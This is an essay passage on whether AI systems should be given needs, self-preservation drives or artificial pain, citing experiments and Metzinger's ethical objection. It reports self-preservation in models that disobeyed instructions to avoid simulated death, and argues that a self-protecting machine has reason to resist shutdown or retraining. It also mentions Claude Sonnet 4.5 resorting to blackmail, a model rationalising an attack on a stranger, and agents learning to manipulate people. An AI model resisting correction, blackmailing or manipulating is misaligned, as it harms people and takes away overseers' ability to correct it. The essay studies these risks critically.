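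Language models may not handle even their own needs well. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models could keep one or more quantities near a target over long runs. They report systematic failures like those of a runaway optimiser, a system that keeps increasing something long after there is enough of it. Describing a need to a model therefore doesn't reliably make it stop when it has enough, as hunger does in an animal by fading once the animal has eaten.

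An outside program can do some of the regulating instead. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that tracks a simulated emotional state and steers a model back towards calm. The controller made models less reactive in 15 of 16 comparisons. Calming a model could be useful, since strengthening the "calm" emotion vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to resort to blackmail, but a calm agent can still be indifferent to people.

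These experiments told an existing language model about its energy rather than training it to have needs, so they mostly show how it role-plays a creature that might starve. Yoshida and Man did train their agents, but those were tiny networks with a handful of possible actions. A better test would train copies of a capable language model with and without needs of their own, and with and without a reward for other people's welfare, then compare how the copies treat strangers in unrelated tasks. If Yoshida and Man's result also holds for language models, the reward for others' welfare will account for most of the difference in how the copies treat strangers.

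### A machine that protects itself

A machine whose goal is to stay in good condition has a reason to resist being switched off or retrained. Almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to resist, but Man and Damasio would make self-preservation a goal in itself, so the machine would aim to survive even when its task no longer required it.

Masumori and Ikegami saw signs of such a conflict in another experiment. They told eight models to fetch treasure, and seven did so every time when the route was safe. When the route crossed deadly poison, three of those seven obeyed in only a third of trials, although nobody had told them to value survival. Three others still obeyed every time. A simulated death is very different from correction by a developer, but the experiment shows that an agent's apparent self-preservation can override its instructions. Training a machine to protect itself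 could make this more common.

Selecting machines for survival can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated a simple creature whose controllers lasted longer when they kept it near food. The simulation replaced expired controllers with mutated copies of survivors. In the first world, the creature was supposed to learn to steer by its sensors, but the surviving controllers pushed it steadily backwards, which happened to keep it just close enough to the food. Shkolnikov warns that a lasting drive could carry unintended behaviour from one task to the next.

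Defenders can reply that engineers choose which needs to build in. A robot could avoid tearing its skin but have no preference about being switched off. They can also argue that needs with set points are safer than a desire for unlimited resources, because a robot with a full battery has no reason to seize more power. Both replies are good, but the first means dropping Man and Damasio's idea that the machine should want to survive. The second works only while power is secure, because even a machine with modest needs has a reason to stockpile if its battery might run out next week.

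Kadambi's group suggests replacing energy with uncertainty or confidence, which avoids some of this but creates another problem. A machine built to reduce its uncertainty can look for evidence, or it can explain away any evidence that makes it less certain. Claude Mythos 5 produced many bad reasons to think that the stranger it was attacking wasn't real, and a need for certainty might have made that worse.

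Marco Iacoboni, one of Kadambi's co-authors, told UCLA Health that without internal costs an AI system has no intrinsic reason to resist manipulation. But needs give manipulators something to threaten. A machine that depends on its energy supply may obey a criminal who can cut off that supply. A machine with needs can also learn to manipulate people. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), a simulated mortal agent learns what to say to a partner from how its words affect its own health. An agent that learns to speak this way has a reason to say whatever gets it help, true or not.

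### Could artificial pain hurt?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger raised a different objection in 2021, when he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. In his view, a system suffers if it is conscious, has a sense of self that it can't recognise as a mere model, and experiences bad states as its own. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could produce a vast number of suffering machines, and we might not recognise their suffering.

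Man and Damasio's proposal comes close to what Metzinger wants to ban. They want machines with a self to protect and an equivalent of feeling, and they present these machines partly as a way to study consciousness. Hardly anyone would think that Yoshida and Man's tiny network suffers when its drive reaches 3.00, but nobody knows where suffering would begin between that network and the machines Man and Damasio propose.

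If artificial pain isn't felt, it is a penalty like any other, and developers could attach it to harming people without giving the machine anything of its own to protect. If it is felt, developers would be giving the machine the capacity to suffer in order to make it behave well. They could justify this only if felt pain produced a kind of concern that penalties and reasons can't. That is hard to believe, because many of Danziger's patients seem to care about other people's pain without ever having felt pain themselves.
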